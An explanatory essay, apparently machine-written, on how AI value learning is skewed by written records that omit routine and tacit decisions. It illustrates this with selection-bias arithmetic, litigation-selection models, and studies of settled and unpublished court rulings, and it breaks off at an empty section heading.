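# Learning human values from written records that omit routine and tacit decisions

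## What is missing from a written record, and why it matters for learning values

Value learning means using people's choices, judgements or texts to infer what they want or believe to be right, so that an AI system can act on it. Much of the evidence comes from written records such as court opinions, medical notes, paid ratings of chatbot answers and constitutions. People usually write these to settle a dispute, justify a decision or meet a duty to document, and they never write down most of the decisions they make in a day. A system trained on these records therefore learns from an unrepresentative sample of human decisions.

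Keeping a confidence can be a tacit decision. A woman tells a friend over dinner that her marriage is in trouble. The next day the friend runs into a mutual acquaintance and doesn't mention it. The friend may not notice making a decision, and nobody writes it down.

The English Court of Appeal wrote 88 numbered paragraphs about a broken confidence in *Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors* (2006). Niema Ash had been a close friend of the Canadian folk musician Loreena McKennitt, and in 2005 she published a book that drew on what McKennitt had told her in private. McKennitt sued. The trial judge, Mr Justice Eady, banned further publication of a significant part of the book, and three appeal judges upheld the ban. The case also produced Eady's own judgment, a confidential appendix to it, and submissions from media organisations including the BBC. Ash said the friendship had lasted almost twenty years,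 and she presumably kept many confidences in that time that left no court record.

### How an AI system learns values from a record

Nobody can write a rule by hand that picks out cats in a video, so engineers train a recogniser on labelled examples. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, proposed the same approach for values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "value learning" more narrowly, to mean learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations, and they know of no proposal that solves the whole problem. One obstacle they describe is that many reward functions (rules that score outcomes numerically) explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a friend might stay silent out of loyalty, fear of an argument, or lack of interest.

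The form of value learning most familiar from chatbots rests on a preference model, a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard version. The model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the predicted chance that a person prefers *y* to a rival *y′* is

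$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now one part of a longer training process, then trains a language model to score well on the preference model. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit the preference model to them, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In the last step, the scores stand in for the people who made the comparisons, so a consideration that never affected a comparison can affect the language model only in some other way.

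### Why a decision leaves no trace

The commonest reason is probably that the decision was routine: those involved took the answer for granted, so they neither argued nor deliberated. Writing takes effort, and here it would tell nobody anything. The McKennitt litigation offers a rare view of this from the other side. Before a 1998 concert tour, McKennitt had Ash and her partner presented with a written contract containing duties of confidentiality. Ash did not sign until long after the tour, and the reason she gave was that she owed those duties anyway. Eady agreed, finding that the contract added little to what the friendship already required. If McKennitt had been a less guarded person there would have been no contract, and the obligation would have been much the same. (Writers show a related habit, reporting bias, when they mention the unusual and leave out what readers already assume.)

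A record can also include a decision but omit the reasons for it, because they were tacit, meaning that the person did not or could not fully put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, apply this line to language models, which depend on what people have been able to put into words and write down. Moral judgements may be especially likely to have tacit reasons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast, automatic intuitions drive most moral judgement and that consciously weighing values plays a smaller part. Ash wrote "Our trust was implicit" when she tried to explain in her book what the friendship rested on.

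When people's reasons are tacit, a record of their choices may be more useful than a list of reasons. Lambert attributes the appeal of RLHF to the fact that people often cannot express their preferences but can still pick the better of two answers. But the resulting records contain little beyond those choices. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically hold the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one, often with a timestamp and only sometimes with an identifier for the rater. Some of the missing reasons can be reconstructed. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can uncover tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and put it into words that help novices. However, the method needs the experts' decisions as input, so it cannot help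 with routine decisions that nobody recorded.

Other decisions are missing because someone had a motive not to record them. McKennitt and Ash had already fought a separate court case over money for a house, and they settled it with a Tomlin order, which lets the parties keep the terms confidential. Eady remarked that all of it would have stayed confidential but for the book. He also closed the hearing of the privacy claim to the public, because an open hearing would have defeated its purpose, and he put the banned passages in an appendix that the public cannot read. So even this very full public file omits the private matter. Confidences are an extreme case, since writing down what one has kept quiet about is itself a small breach, but doctors, companies and governments also have reasons to leave things unrecorded.

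### The arithmetic of a skewed record

The recording probability of a kind of decision is the chance that a decision of that kind leaves a usable written trace. It can depend on accidental things. The appeal in the McKennitt case went ahead because a judge thought it might clarify a developing area of law, even if it did not change the outcome. If the law had been settled, the 88-paragraph appeal judgment would probably not exist. When recording probabilities differ between kinds of decision, the recorded cases differ systematically from all cases, and the resulting error is called selection bias.

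Its size follows from one formula. The share of a kind of case in the record is proportional to its true share times its recording probability. With true shares *s* and recording probabilities *p*, the recorded share of kind *k* is

$$r_k = \frac{s_k\,p_k}{\sum_j s_j\,p_j}.$$

*On Size Biased Kumaraswamy Distribution* (2016) traces this idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted to model the bias that comes from how cases are found, and to C. R. Rao, who later turned it into a general theory. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) gives the version for continuous quantities. As an example, it mentions that journals are more likely to publish studies with small p-values, so published studies overstate how often experiments succeed.

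The following example applies the formula to invented numbers. People in a town make 1,000 decisions about whether to keep a confidence. Of these, 950 are routine, and the person keeps the confidence in all of them. The other 50 are contested, meaning that people disagreed enough to argue, sue, vote or ask for a ruling, and the person keeps the confidence in 25 of them. Two per cent of the routine decisions and 60 per cent of the contested ones leave a written record, whatever the person decided.

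| Kind of decision | Made | Confidence kept | Recording probability | In the record | Kept, in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 950 | 950 | 2% | 19 | 19 |
| Contested | 50 | 25 | 60% | 30 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 975 (97.5%) | | 49 | 34 (69%) |

Contested cases make up 5 per cent of the cases that arise in this town but 61 per cent of those in its written record. Someone who reads all 49 recorded cases accurately and without prejudice will conclude that people there keep confidences 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 97.5 per cent.

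Only the ratio of the two recording probabilities matters. The odds of a contested case against a routine one start at 1 to 19, and a thirtyfold advantage in recording raises them to 30 to 19. Halving both probabilities would leave those odds unchanged. A bigger archive would not correct the error either. A million decisions would yield about 49,000 records and the same wrong figure of 69 per cent, with a much narrower margin of error.

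The example also shows what statisticians mean by data missing not at random: whether an item is missing depends on its own unseen value. Of the 975 kept confidences, 34 are on record, or 3.5 per cent. Of the 25 broken ones, 15 are, or 60 per cent. The thing one wants to know, whether the person kept quiet, affects the chance of ever finding out. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) sets this beside the two milder conditions in Donald Rubin's classification of 1976. Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any variable, in which case the record is smaller but fair. They are missing at random, a confusing name, when the chance depends only on things the analyst can observe. (A close relative is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for cases in which an earlier human decision caused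 someone to observe them.)

The third condition is hard because different worlds can leave the same record. Suppose a second town in which people make only 38 routine decisions and write down half of them, with the contested cases as before. Its record also has 49 cases, 34 of them kept, yet the true rate there is 63 in 88, or 72 per cent. Nothing in the two archives distinguishes the towns, so someone has to go and count the decisions people actually make.

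Counting the routine decisions would correct the first town's figures, because its record is representative within each kind of decision. Other records may not be. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) uses the term self-censoring for cases where a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself. Suppose every contested case in which the secret came out leaves a file, but only one in five of those in which it was kept does. This seems plausible, since people have little to sue over when a quarrel ends with the secret intact. The record still has 30 contested cases, but the person keeps the confidence in only 5 of them, while the true rate is one half. An outside count of routine decisions would not correct this error.

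Weighting can correct for uneven recording only if every kind of decision has some chance of being recorded, a condition called coverage. Survey statisticians call the recording probability an inclusion probability. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) explains the usual remedy of weighting each sampled unit by one divided by that probability, which is roughly the number of units it stands for. In the first town, each recorded routine decision stands for 50 and each contested one for 1⅔, and the weighted rate is 97.5 per cent. A web survey lacks coverage of households without internet. Similarly, if the recording probability of routine confidences fell from 2 per cent to zero, the record would hold 30 cases, half of them kept, and no routine cases to weight.

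Coverage is harder to state for preference models because nearly every possible prompt and answer is absent from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the condition to the texts' underlying features instead, requiring that each combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects. For example, a learner whose only examples of betrayed confidences involve a famous person and a publisher cannot tell whether the betrayal or the publicity was wrong.

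### Two different mistakes

A learner can misjudge how common a practice is or what the norm requires in a given case. A system that took the town's record as representative would make the first mistake. It would estimate that people break confidences about 31 per cent of the time, twelve times the true rate, and might well advise people to tell their friends nothing.

It is less clear whether the second mistake follows. In the first version of the example, the record gives the right rate for each kind of case, 19 out of 19 for routine decisions and 15 out of 30 for contested ones. A learner that could tell the two kinds apart would predict both correctly. This is hard in practice because cases are labeled "contested" only afterwards, and the friend at dinner does not know whether the conversation will end in court. A norm also differs from a rate, since breaking a confidence does not become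 half acceptable because people broke half of the contested ones.

The best reason to doubt that a skewed record must teach skewed norms is that disputes sometimes force people to spell out the obvious. The book described McKennitt's cottage, where Ash's partner had done building work. Eady wrote that whether a person enters a home to do a job or as a guest, "it would clearly be understood that the details are not to be published". A system that read the reasoning, and not just who won, could learn this routine norm from a single case.

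But the same ruling could mislead a learner. Eady refused to protect many passages, some because he found them "anodyne", and the Court of Appeal approved, since the law protects only against fairly serious intrusions. A learner could easily conclude that it is fine to repeat anodyne things told in confidence. Most friends would probably disagree, but their objections would never reach a court. The ruling also applies a two-stage test, asking whether the information is private and then weighing privacy against freedom of expression. The test suits a judge deciding whether to ban a book, but it would be a strange way to decide whether to mention a friend's marriage at a party. Lord Justice Buxton, who wrote the leading judgment, noted that recent leading cases were unrepresentative because they concerned information taken without permission, whereas in the vast majority of cases the duty of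 confidence arises from a relationship or transaction between the parties.

Judgments that people have never had to put into words in a dispute are even harder to learn. Soares imagines a training set that rates happy people high and suffering people low. It has no examples of mechanical dolls that imitate happiness and are rated worthless, so a system trained on it might build such dolls. He asks how many other "too obvious" insights such data would lack, and suggests that a safe learner would have to identify the dimensions on which it has no examples and ask its operators about them. He also notes that the system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and not ask whether the people need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest.

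## Lawsuits that reach trial

In the invented town above, a contested decision was equally likely to leave a record whichever way it went. Real legal disputes differ because people settle or drop most of them, and whether they do so depends partly on who would have won in court. Legal scholars have argued about the resulting bias for forty years, which makes litigation a good example of selection in a real record.

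According to *The Visible Trial*, fewer than 2 per cent of civil cases filed in US federal district courts from 1980 to 2019 had a trial. The rest did not all settle, because judges end many cases by ruling on motions before trial. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, suggest that the popular belief that 95 per cent of cases settle may come from a misreading of a 1962 study of car insurance claims. In that study, only 4 per cent of claims went to trial, but another 32 per cent closed with no trial and no payment. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and say it is often 20 per cent or lower elsewhere.

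### Disputes on a line

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which disputes the parties fail to settle. In their model, each dispute is a point $y$ on a line. In a negligence case, for example, the less care the defendant took, the further right the dispute lies. The legal standard is a fixed point $y^*$. At trial, the plaintiff would win if $y \ge y^*$, and the defendant would win otherwise.

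Both sides know where $y^*$ is, but neither knows exactly where their own dispute lies. The plaintiff's estimate is $y_p = y + \varepsilon_p$ and the defendant's is $y_d = y + \varepsilon_d$. The errors $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_d$ are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Since both sides know they may be wrong, each converts its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff would win:

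$$P_p = \Phi\left(\frac{y_p - y^*}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P_d = \Phi\left(\frac{y_d - y^*}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and $P_d$ is the defendant's estimate of the *plaintiff's* chances.

The rest is bargaining. Let $J$ be the damages at stake, $C_p$ and $C_d$ what a trial would cost each side, and $S_p$ and $S_d$ what settling would cost them. The plaintiff will accept no less than $P_pJ - C_p + S_p$, and the defendant will pay no more than $P_dJ + C_d - S_d$. If the first figure is higher than the second, no price suits both and they go to trial. Writing $C$ for the two trial costs together and $S$ for the two settlement costs, this happens when

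$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}.$$

So a trial requires the plaintiff to be more optimistic than the defendant, by a margin that depends on how much money a settlement would save. The model also assumes that the parties settle whenever a price would suit both. Klerman and Lee point out that this assumption is much less obvious, since people can bargain badly.

In an invented case, £100,000 is at stake and each side would spend £15,000 on a trial or £5,000 on a settlement. The case goes to trial only if the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. In Klerman and Lee's illustration, the plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly at the standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation to the left. The plaintiff therefore puts the plaintiff's chance at 50 per cent and the defendant puts it at 16 per cent, a gap of 34 points.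 With the invented sums, the plaintiff wants at least £40,000 and the defendant will pay at most £26,000, so they go to trial.

If both estimates move two standard deviations to the left, the two sides still disagree by the same distance on the line, but their probabilities are 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, a gap of about 2 points. The gap is also small far to the right, where the plaintiff might put their chance of winning at 99.9 per cent and the defendant might put it at 97.7 per cent. The plaintiff would accept as little as about £90,000 and the defendant would pay up to £108,000, so they settle.

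The chance of a trial works like the recording probability in the previous section, falling with distance from the standard. With the costs above, 32 per cent of disputes exactly at the standard go to trial. At that point each side's probability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the plaintiff's exceeds the defendant's by more than 0.2 in 32 per cent of pairs. The share of disputes that go to trial falls to about 9 per cent at two standard deviations from the standard and to between 1 and 2 per cent at three. Trials therefore overrepresent close cases, but most close cases still settle and a few clear ones go to trial.

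### Five hypotheses

Priest and Klein supported their conclusions with simulations and graphs, and readers have disagreed about exactly what they claimed. More than thirty years later, Lee and Klerman (2016) separated the claims and supplied proofs in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*. The table lists the five claims that later writers have argued about most.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status in theory |
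| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved, under a wide range of assumptions |
| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches one half | Proved for equal stakes |
| Fifty-percent bias | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to one half than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if the parties predict very accurately, otherwise only sometimes |
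| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved as a limit |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the legal standard | False in general |

The article became famous for its limit result. As errors shrink, only disputes in a narrow band around $y^*$ go to trial. In a narrow enough band, any smooth distribution has about as many disputes on one side as on the other, so plaintiffs win about half of them. This holds wherever the standard is and whatever the full set of disputes looks like.

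Real courts are probably a long way from that limit. Priest and Klein thought they were close to it because they took a trial rate of 1 per cent to mean that 99 per cent of cases settled. At the limit there would be no trials to study. Short of it, selection is only partial, as the 32 and 9 per cent above illustrate, so a change in the law can still change the win rate. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, conclude that selection reduces the effect of legal change on win rates but does not remove it.

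The evidence on win rates is mixed. Nearly all studies that check whether plaintiffs win half of trials find that they don't, but few test the theory properly, because stakes are often unequal and nobody knows how the settled cases would have ended. More tellingly, the economist Joel Waldfogel found that win rates were very close to one half where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, and varied widely where trials were common. In an earlier version of that work, *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, Waldfogel (1993) also inferred that plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property cases and defendants have more at stake in tort cases, which concern wrongful injury. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) fitted the model to trial rates and win rates together, and it matched four of six types of case.

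When one side has more to lose at trial, it is more likely to settle. A doctor who loses a malpractice case pays damages and may also lose patients, so the doctor will settle even close cases and fight only the ones that look safe. Plaintiffs then lose most trials. The statistical support for this is weak. Klerman and Lee cite one rigorous test, in which plaintiffs won slightly less often when defendants had more to lose, but the result was of borderline significance.

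The same review found only one direct test of the no-inferences hypothesis. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that workers bring weaker discrimination claims in recessions, when they have less chance of a new job and more reason to sue. If nothing about the cases could be inferred from win rates, plaintiffs should win as often in recessions as at other times, but they won less often.

### When one side knows more

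In the Priest–Klein model, both sides are equally ignorant. At about the same time, economists built models in which one side has private information, and these predict that a different set of disputes will reach trial. In a screening model, the uninformed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In a signalling model, the informed side makes the offer, and the other side tries to infer from it what the informed side knows.

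In another invented example, half the defendants would lose at trial with 80 per cent probability and the other half with 20 per cent. Each defendant knows which kind they are, but the plaintiff doesn't. Damages are £100,000, and a trial costs each side £10,000. If the plaintiff demands £90,000, the first kind of defendant pays, because a trial would cost them as much on average. The second kind expects a trial to cost only £30,000 and refuses. The plaintiff makes this demand because it brings in £50,000 on average, while a demand low enough for everyone to accept would bring in £30,000. Plaintiffs then win 20 per cent of trials, although they would have won 50 per cent if every case had gone to trial.

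No trial in this example is a close call. In general, cases favouring the better-informed side are overrepresented at trial, so that side wins more often. The size of the effect depends on the mix of people involved, and the economist Steven Shavell proved that any frequency of plaintiff victory is possible in such models. Models in which both sides have partial information can produce the Priest–Klein pattern under some conditions. In nearly all of these models, tried cases differ from settled ones, but how they differ varies between models, and someone trying to correct the record would need to know how.

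### Comparing settled cases with tried ones

Researchers can rarely tell how settled cases would have ended, because settlements leave so few records. Medical malpractice is an exception, since insurers keep files on the claims they settle. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judge whether a medical error had caused the injury. The reviewers found error in 63 per cent of the claims. Of the claims without error, 23 per cent went to trial, against 10 per cent of those with error. At those rates, claims without error made up more than half of the trials, though they were only 37 per cent of the injury claims that the reviewers judged.

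Someone who saw only the verdicts would underestimate how often these claims are paid and overestimate the size of the payments. Plaintiffs won 21 per cent of the trials, while insurers paid in 61 per cent of the claims that closed out of court. Even where the reviewers found an error, plaintiffs won only 43 per cent of the trials. The average award to a winning plaintiff was nearly twice the average payment out of court.

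This is good evidence of selection, though not of the kind that sends close calls to trial. More than half the claims without error showed little or no sign of one. The results fit better with doctors having more to lose than their patients, or knowing more about what happened. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that payment was more likely to go against the merits of a claim when the reviewers thought the question of error was close. One weakness is that the reviewers could see how each claim had ended, although they were told to ignore it. Medical error is also not the same as legal negligence.

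In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime or their relatives could prosecute privately and then settle, but for part of the century judges sent defendants to a jury even after a settlement. Jurors came from the area and were supposed to know the facts already, so a trial could go ahead without the prosecutor's help. In one case from 1247, John son of Benedict had accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him. John had found them fishing on another man's property without permission and asked them for a pledge, probably that they would appear in court if sued. Ivo refused and hit him with a hatchet, and the men later dragged him through a window of Ivo's house and raised the alarm, claiming he was a thief. John and Ivo settled. The jurors reported the settlement but still told the story and found Ivo guilty, and he had to promise the king forty marks, a very large sum.

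Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, compared the verdicts in such cases. Juries found defendants guilty as charged in 82 per cent of settled cases and 37 per cent of litigated ones. (The 2025 review by Klerman and Lee reverses these two figures.) When prosecutors dropped a case without settling, juries found 74 per cent of defendants innocent. The pattern makes sense if defendants had more at stake than prosecutors, because guilty defendants would then have had good reason to settle. They probably did have more at stake, since a guilty defendant usually paid a large fine to the king and the prosecutor received none of it. However, many records lack a verdict or don't make clear whether the parties settled, and jurors may sometimes have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman thinks the missing cases would remove the gap only if they were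 implausibly different from the recorded ones.

A third comparison found almost no selection. Since 1957, New York has required lawyers working for a share of the winnings to file a closing statement for each case with the amount recovered, even when the parties settle. The statements are confidential, but Helland and colleagues obtained a court order to see those from Manhattan and the Bronx for 2004 to 2013. They found that 84 per cent of cases settled and that settled and litigated cases had almost the same average recovery, counting a loss at trial as zero.

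*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that the whole distributions were similar too, and built a model without selection bias to explain them. But it also showed that generalised versions of the Priest–Klein, screening and signalling models could produce the same data. Leandra Lederman's study of the US tax court found that cases with higher stakes were more likely to go to trial, so the New York result may not hold elsewhere. The New York result also concerns only money. Two groups of cases can be worth the same on average but involve quite different conduct, and a closing statement doesn't explain why anyone thought the sum was fair.

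### How many court cases are easy?

If clear disputes settle, the cases left in court should mostly be hard, but many judges report that only a small minority of their cases are. Fischman showed in 2021 that dissent rates and other common indicators cannot identify the share of easy cases in appeal courts. Two recent studies try forecasting instead, counting a case as easy if someone can predict its outcome.

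*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. A language model extracted facts from each document. A second program forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, based on these facts, the outcomes of similar earlier cases, and the histories of the judges and law firms. It made a new forecast at every filing, using only what was on the record by then. The researchers trained the forecasting program on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the rest.

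The program's forecasts were right 61 per cent of the time. Always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome in the test cases, would have been right 45 per cent of the time. The program gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent for about one document in twenty, and those forecasts were right 95 to 97 per cent of the time. Lera and colleagues treat one in twenty as a lower bound on the share of easy cases, because a forecast can be uncertain when the law is clear but important evidence is missing from the file.

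To measure how hard a case was, they used the entropy of its forecast,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is zero when the program is certain and about 1.10 when it gives each outcome one chance in three. On the simple view that easy cases settle, settlements should be commonest where entropy is lowest. Instead, only about a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled. The figure rose to more than half at low to intermediate entropy and fell again to about a third for the least predictable.

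Part of this curve is arithmetic, because settlement is one of the three outcomes in the forecast and near-certain forecasts were mostly of wins or losses. Coding also contributes, because settlements that appear in court files only as dismissals count as losses for the plaintiff. A plausible explanation for the rest is that many clear cases are uncontested, such as a debt claim where the defendant never responds and the court enters judgment by default. Bargaining models assume that both sides are willing to fight. If one side doesn't turn up, an easy case can end in a judgment instead of a settlement.

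Court files may hold many routine cases, but with little argument in them. Hard cases also last longer. Forecasts became less certain, on average, as cases went on, because the easy ones had already ended. Among cases of the same final length, there was no such trend. A system that learns values from every document in a court's files will therefore get many documents from each hard case but may get only one or two from an easy one.

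Cases near the top of the court system fit Priest and Klein's account better. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court material and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 82 per cent of case outcomes correctly. Stiglitz points out that a win rate of one half proves little, because half the cases might have been certain wins and the rest certain losses. The model's forecasts can help show whether the cases were close. They clustered a little above one half, with an average predicted chance of 65 per cent that the Court would reverse the lower court, and there were few sure losers. The tilt towards reversal is plausibly there because the justices tend to choose cases in which they want to correct a lower court.

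This is weaker support for the theory than it might seem. A program with no information about a case would also give a middling forecast, close to the Court's usual rate of reversal, and Stiglitz suspects that the model defaulted to that rate when it had little other information. The test also covers only one term. And the justices choose the cases they hear, so the result may not apply to a county court that hears mostly debt cases.

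### What verdicts alone can teach

Plaintiffs won 21 per cent of trials in the malpractice study, but the verdicts alone do not show why. A learner that saw only the verdicts might conclude that doctors seldom make mistakes, or that the law demands little of them. The low rate could also be due to which cases reach trial. Doctors may settle the cases they expect to lose because they have more to lose, or refuse to settle the cases they expect to win because they know more than their patients. The insurers' files, which the learner would not see, help distinguish these explanations because reviewers found error in most of the claims.

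Changes in win rates, and comparisons between them, are somewhat safer to interpret. If plaintiffs begin to win more trials of the same kind after a new statute, and nothing else has altered the stakes or what each side knows, the law has probably moved in their favour, and by more than the rise in their win rate suggests. But Lee and Klerman mention a version of the Priest–Klein model in which the parties predict outcomes very accurately and a change that favours plaintiffs can *lower* their win rate.

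A learner that also had the facts of each case could learn more, because a verdict shows which side of the standard a set of facts falls on, and two similar cases with opposite verdicts show roughly where the standard lies. It would still not learn how far a case was from the standard. In the Priest–Klein model, a slightly careless defendant and a grossly careless one both lose, but people's views about blame depend a great deal on how careless the defendant was.

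The line in the model also leaves out most of what people do, because it contains only disputes and most conduct never leads to one. Earlier research cited by Studdert and colleagues found that the great majority of patients injured by negligence do not sue, and patients whose treatment went well have nothing to sue about. *The Trouble with Cases* argues that litigation tends to bring up atypical events, so policy based on it rests on a distorted picture of the activity it is meant to regulate. A learner of norms would get a similarly distorted picture of good medical care, because it would encounter such care mainly in lawyers' arguments that it was missing.

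Settlements might help fill the gap, because they show what both sides could accept, but their terms seldom survive. The roll from 1247 records the forty marks that Ivo promised the king, but not what he gave John.

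## Published court opinions as a source of norms for AI

Some legal scholars want AI systems to learn how to behave partly from court opinions, the texts in which courts explain their rulings. But many rulings come with no opinion, or with a short one that is hard to find.

### From filing to database

Siegelman and Donohue found in 1990 that 80 to 90 per cent of the employment discrimination cases filed in US federal court produced no published opinion, and that the published cases differed systematically from the rest. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the two sides settle in the first month, the judge has made no ruling to explain.

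If the judge does write an opinion, a researcher might look for it in three places. The printed law reports hold the opinions selected for publication. Commercial databases such as Westlaw and Lexis add many unpublished ones. PACER, the federal courts' filing system, holds nearly everything, but it charges by the page and has no keyword search. Boyd, Kim and Schlanger concluded in 2020 that the work of the district courts looks different depending on which of these sources a researcher uses. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) quotes their phrase "vast variation in visibility" and asks whether the same is true of the courts of appeals.

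If the worker loses and appeals, the case goes to one of twelve regional courts of appeals, known as circuits. About a third of appeals end on procedural grounds, often because the person appealing withdrew or missed a required step. Most of the others get a ruling on the merits, but the judges select only about 12 per cent of those rulings for publication. Published rulings bind lower courts and later panels of the same court. Lawyers may cite unpublished rulings too, and for years they assumed that the Westlaw and Lexis databases held nearly all of them. Both companies told McAlister that their coverage was complete.

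Lexis, the fullest database, was missing at least 27 per cent of the merits rulings that the twelve circuits reported for the year to September 2017. The circuits reported 34,045 rulings, while Lexis returned 24,826 documents for the same period. In most circuits, about a quarter or more of the rulings were missing.

| Loss | Share | Cases counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuit produces no published opinion | 80–90% | Federal employment discrimination cases | Siegelman and Donohue |
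| Appeal ends on procedural grounds | About 33% | Federal appeals, 2018 | McAlister |
| Merits ruling is unpublished | About 88% | Federal appeals, 2018 | McAlister |
| Merits ruling is missing from the databases | At least 27% | Federal appeals, 2017 | McAlister |

These percentages have different bases, so their product would be meaningless. The last one also compares totals taken from summary tables. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, Rantanen's response to McAlister's article, lists this as a limitation, along with the omission of the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeal court. The comparison probably understates the gap, because the database totals include duplicates and procedural orders. The gap also varies from year to year. In 2018, Lexis returned more documents than there were merits rulings, while Westlaw had at most 78 per cent of the rulings.

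McAlister checked the totals by retrieving a year of rulings from the First Circuit, which covers part of New England and Puerto Rico. Of 625 ordinary appeals decided on the merits, 253 were missing from all three databases examined because of how the court labels its rulings. It posts those it labels "opinions" on its free website, where the databases collect them, but leaves those it labels "judgments" on PACER, which charges for access and from which the databases seldom collect.

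This loss is much easier to repair than the loss of a confidential settlement, because the missing rulings exist and an AI developer could get them. McAlister spent only about $80 on PACER fees for the First Circuit data and got the texts through free academic access to another service. Coverage, in the sense used earlier, holds for these rulings because each has some chance of entering a dataset.

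### Whose appeals get short rulings

One of the missing rulings concerned a prisoner, Antonio Jones, who had sued without a lawyer. Jones alleged that an officer pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground with his arms and legs in restraints, soon after knee surgery, and told him to "die quick". The trial judge had ruled for the officer without a trial. In 2017 the First Circuit set aside that part of the decision and sent the case back to the trial court because a jury could find that the officer had used force maliciously. Its ruling was more than 1,000 words long. Nationally, state prisoners and others in the same category won fewer than 5 per cent of their appeals that year. A lawyer searching any of the three databases for First Circuit cases on pepper spray would not have found this one.

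Jones's ruling was unusually detailed. Half of the 253 missing rulings had 140 words or fewer, and a fifth cited no earlier case. About 90 per cent upheld the decision under appeal. Two-thirds were in criminal appeals, which made up less than a third of the circuit's rulings on the merits. People without lawyers brought about half of the appeals behind the missing rulings, compared with 32 per cent of all appeals the circuit closed.

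*Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister, 2023) extended the comparison to all twelve regional circuits, using more than 11,000 hand-coded rulings from a six-month period. People without lawyers, who bring nearly half of federal appeals, received rulings about half as long as those in appeals with lawyers, holding constant the outcome, whether the court published the ruling, and whether it heard oral argument. More than 5,000 rulings that gave reasons were missing from the database used in the study, and 85 per cent of these involved prisoners, criminal defendants, people without lawful or permanent immigration status, or other marginalised litigants.

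Unpublished rulings are short partly by design. Federal caseloads grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, and judges began using these rulings to save time for hard cases, reasoning that a ruling that makes no new law needs little explanation. Staff lawyers now draft many of them for judges to approve. In 2017 the Eighth Circuit gave no reasons in 57.5 per cent of its merits rulings, while four other circuits reported almost no such rulings. A dataset may therefore include a routine appeal but give a learner very little information about why the court decided as it did.

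A language model trained on raw text learns by predicting one piece of text after another, so a long opinion affects it more than a short one. Of 1,000 merits rulings, about 120 are published. If 270 of the unpublished rulings are missing from the database, about 610 unpublished ones remain. Suppose, for illustration, that a published opinion has 5,000 words and an unpublished one has 500. The published opinions are then about 16 per cent of the rulings in the database but about two-thirds of its text.

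Courts leave some important rulings unpublished, as Jones's case shows. A learner that never sees prisoners win might infer that officers owe prisoners less than they actually do. Leaving rulings unpublished can also change the law. McAlister argues that rulings with little reasoning slow the development of constitutional rights, since claimants often need an earlier case to show that an official broke a settled rule.

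### Rules that judges apply without naming them

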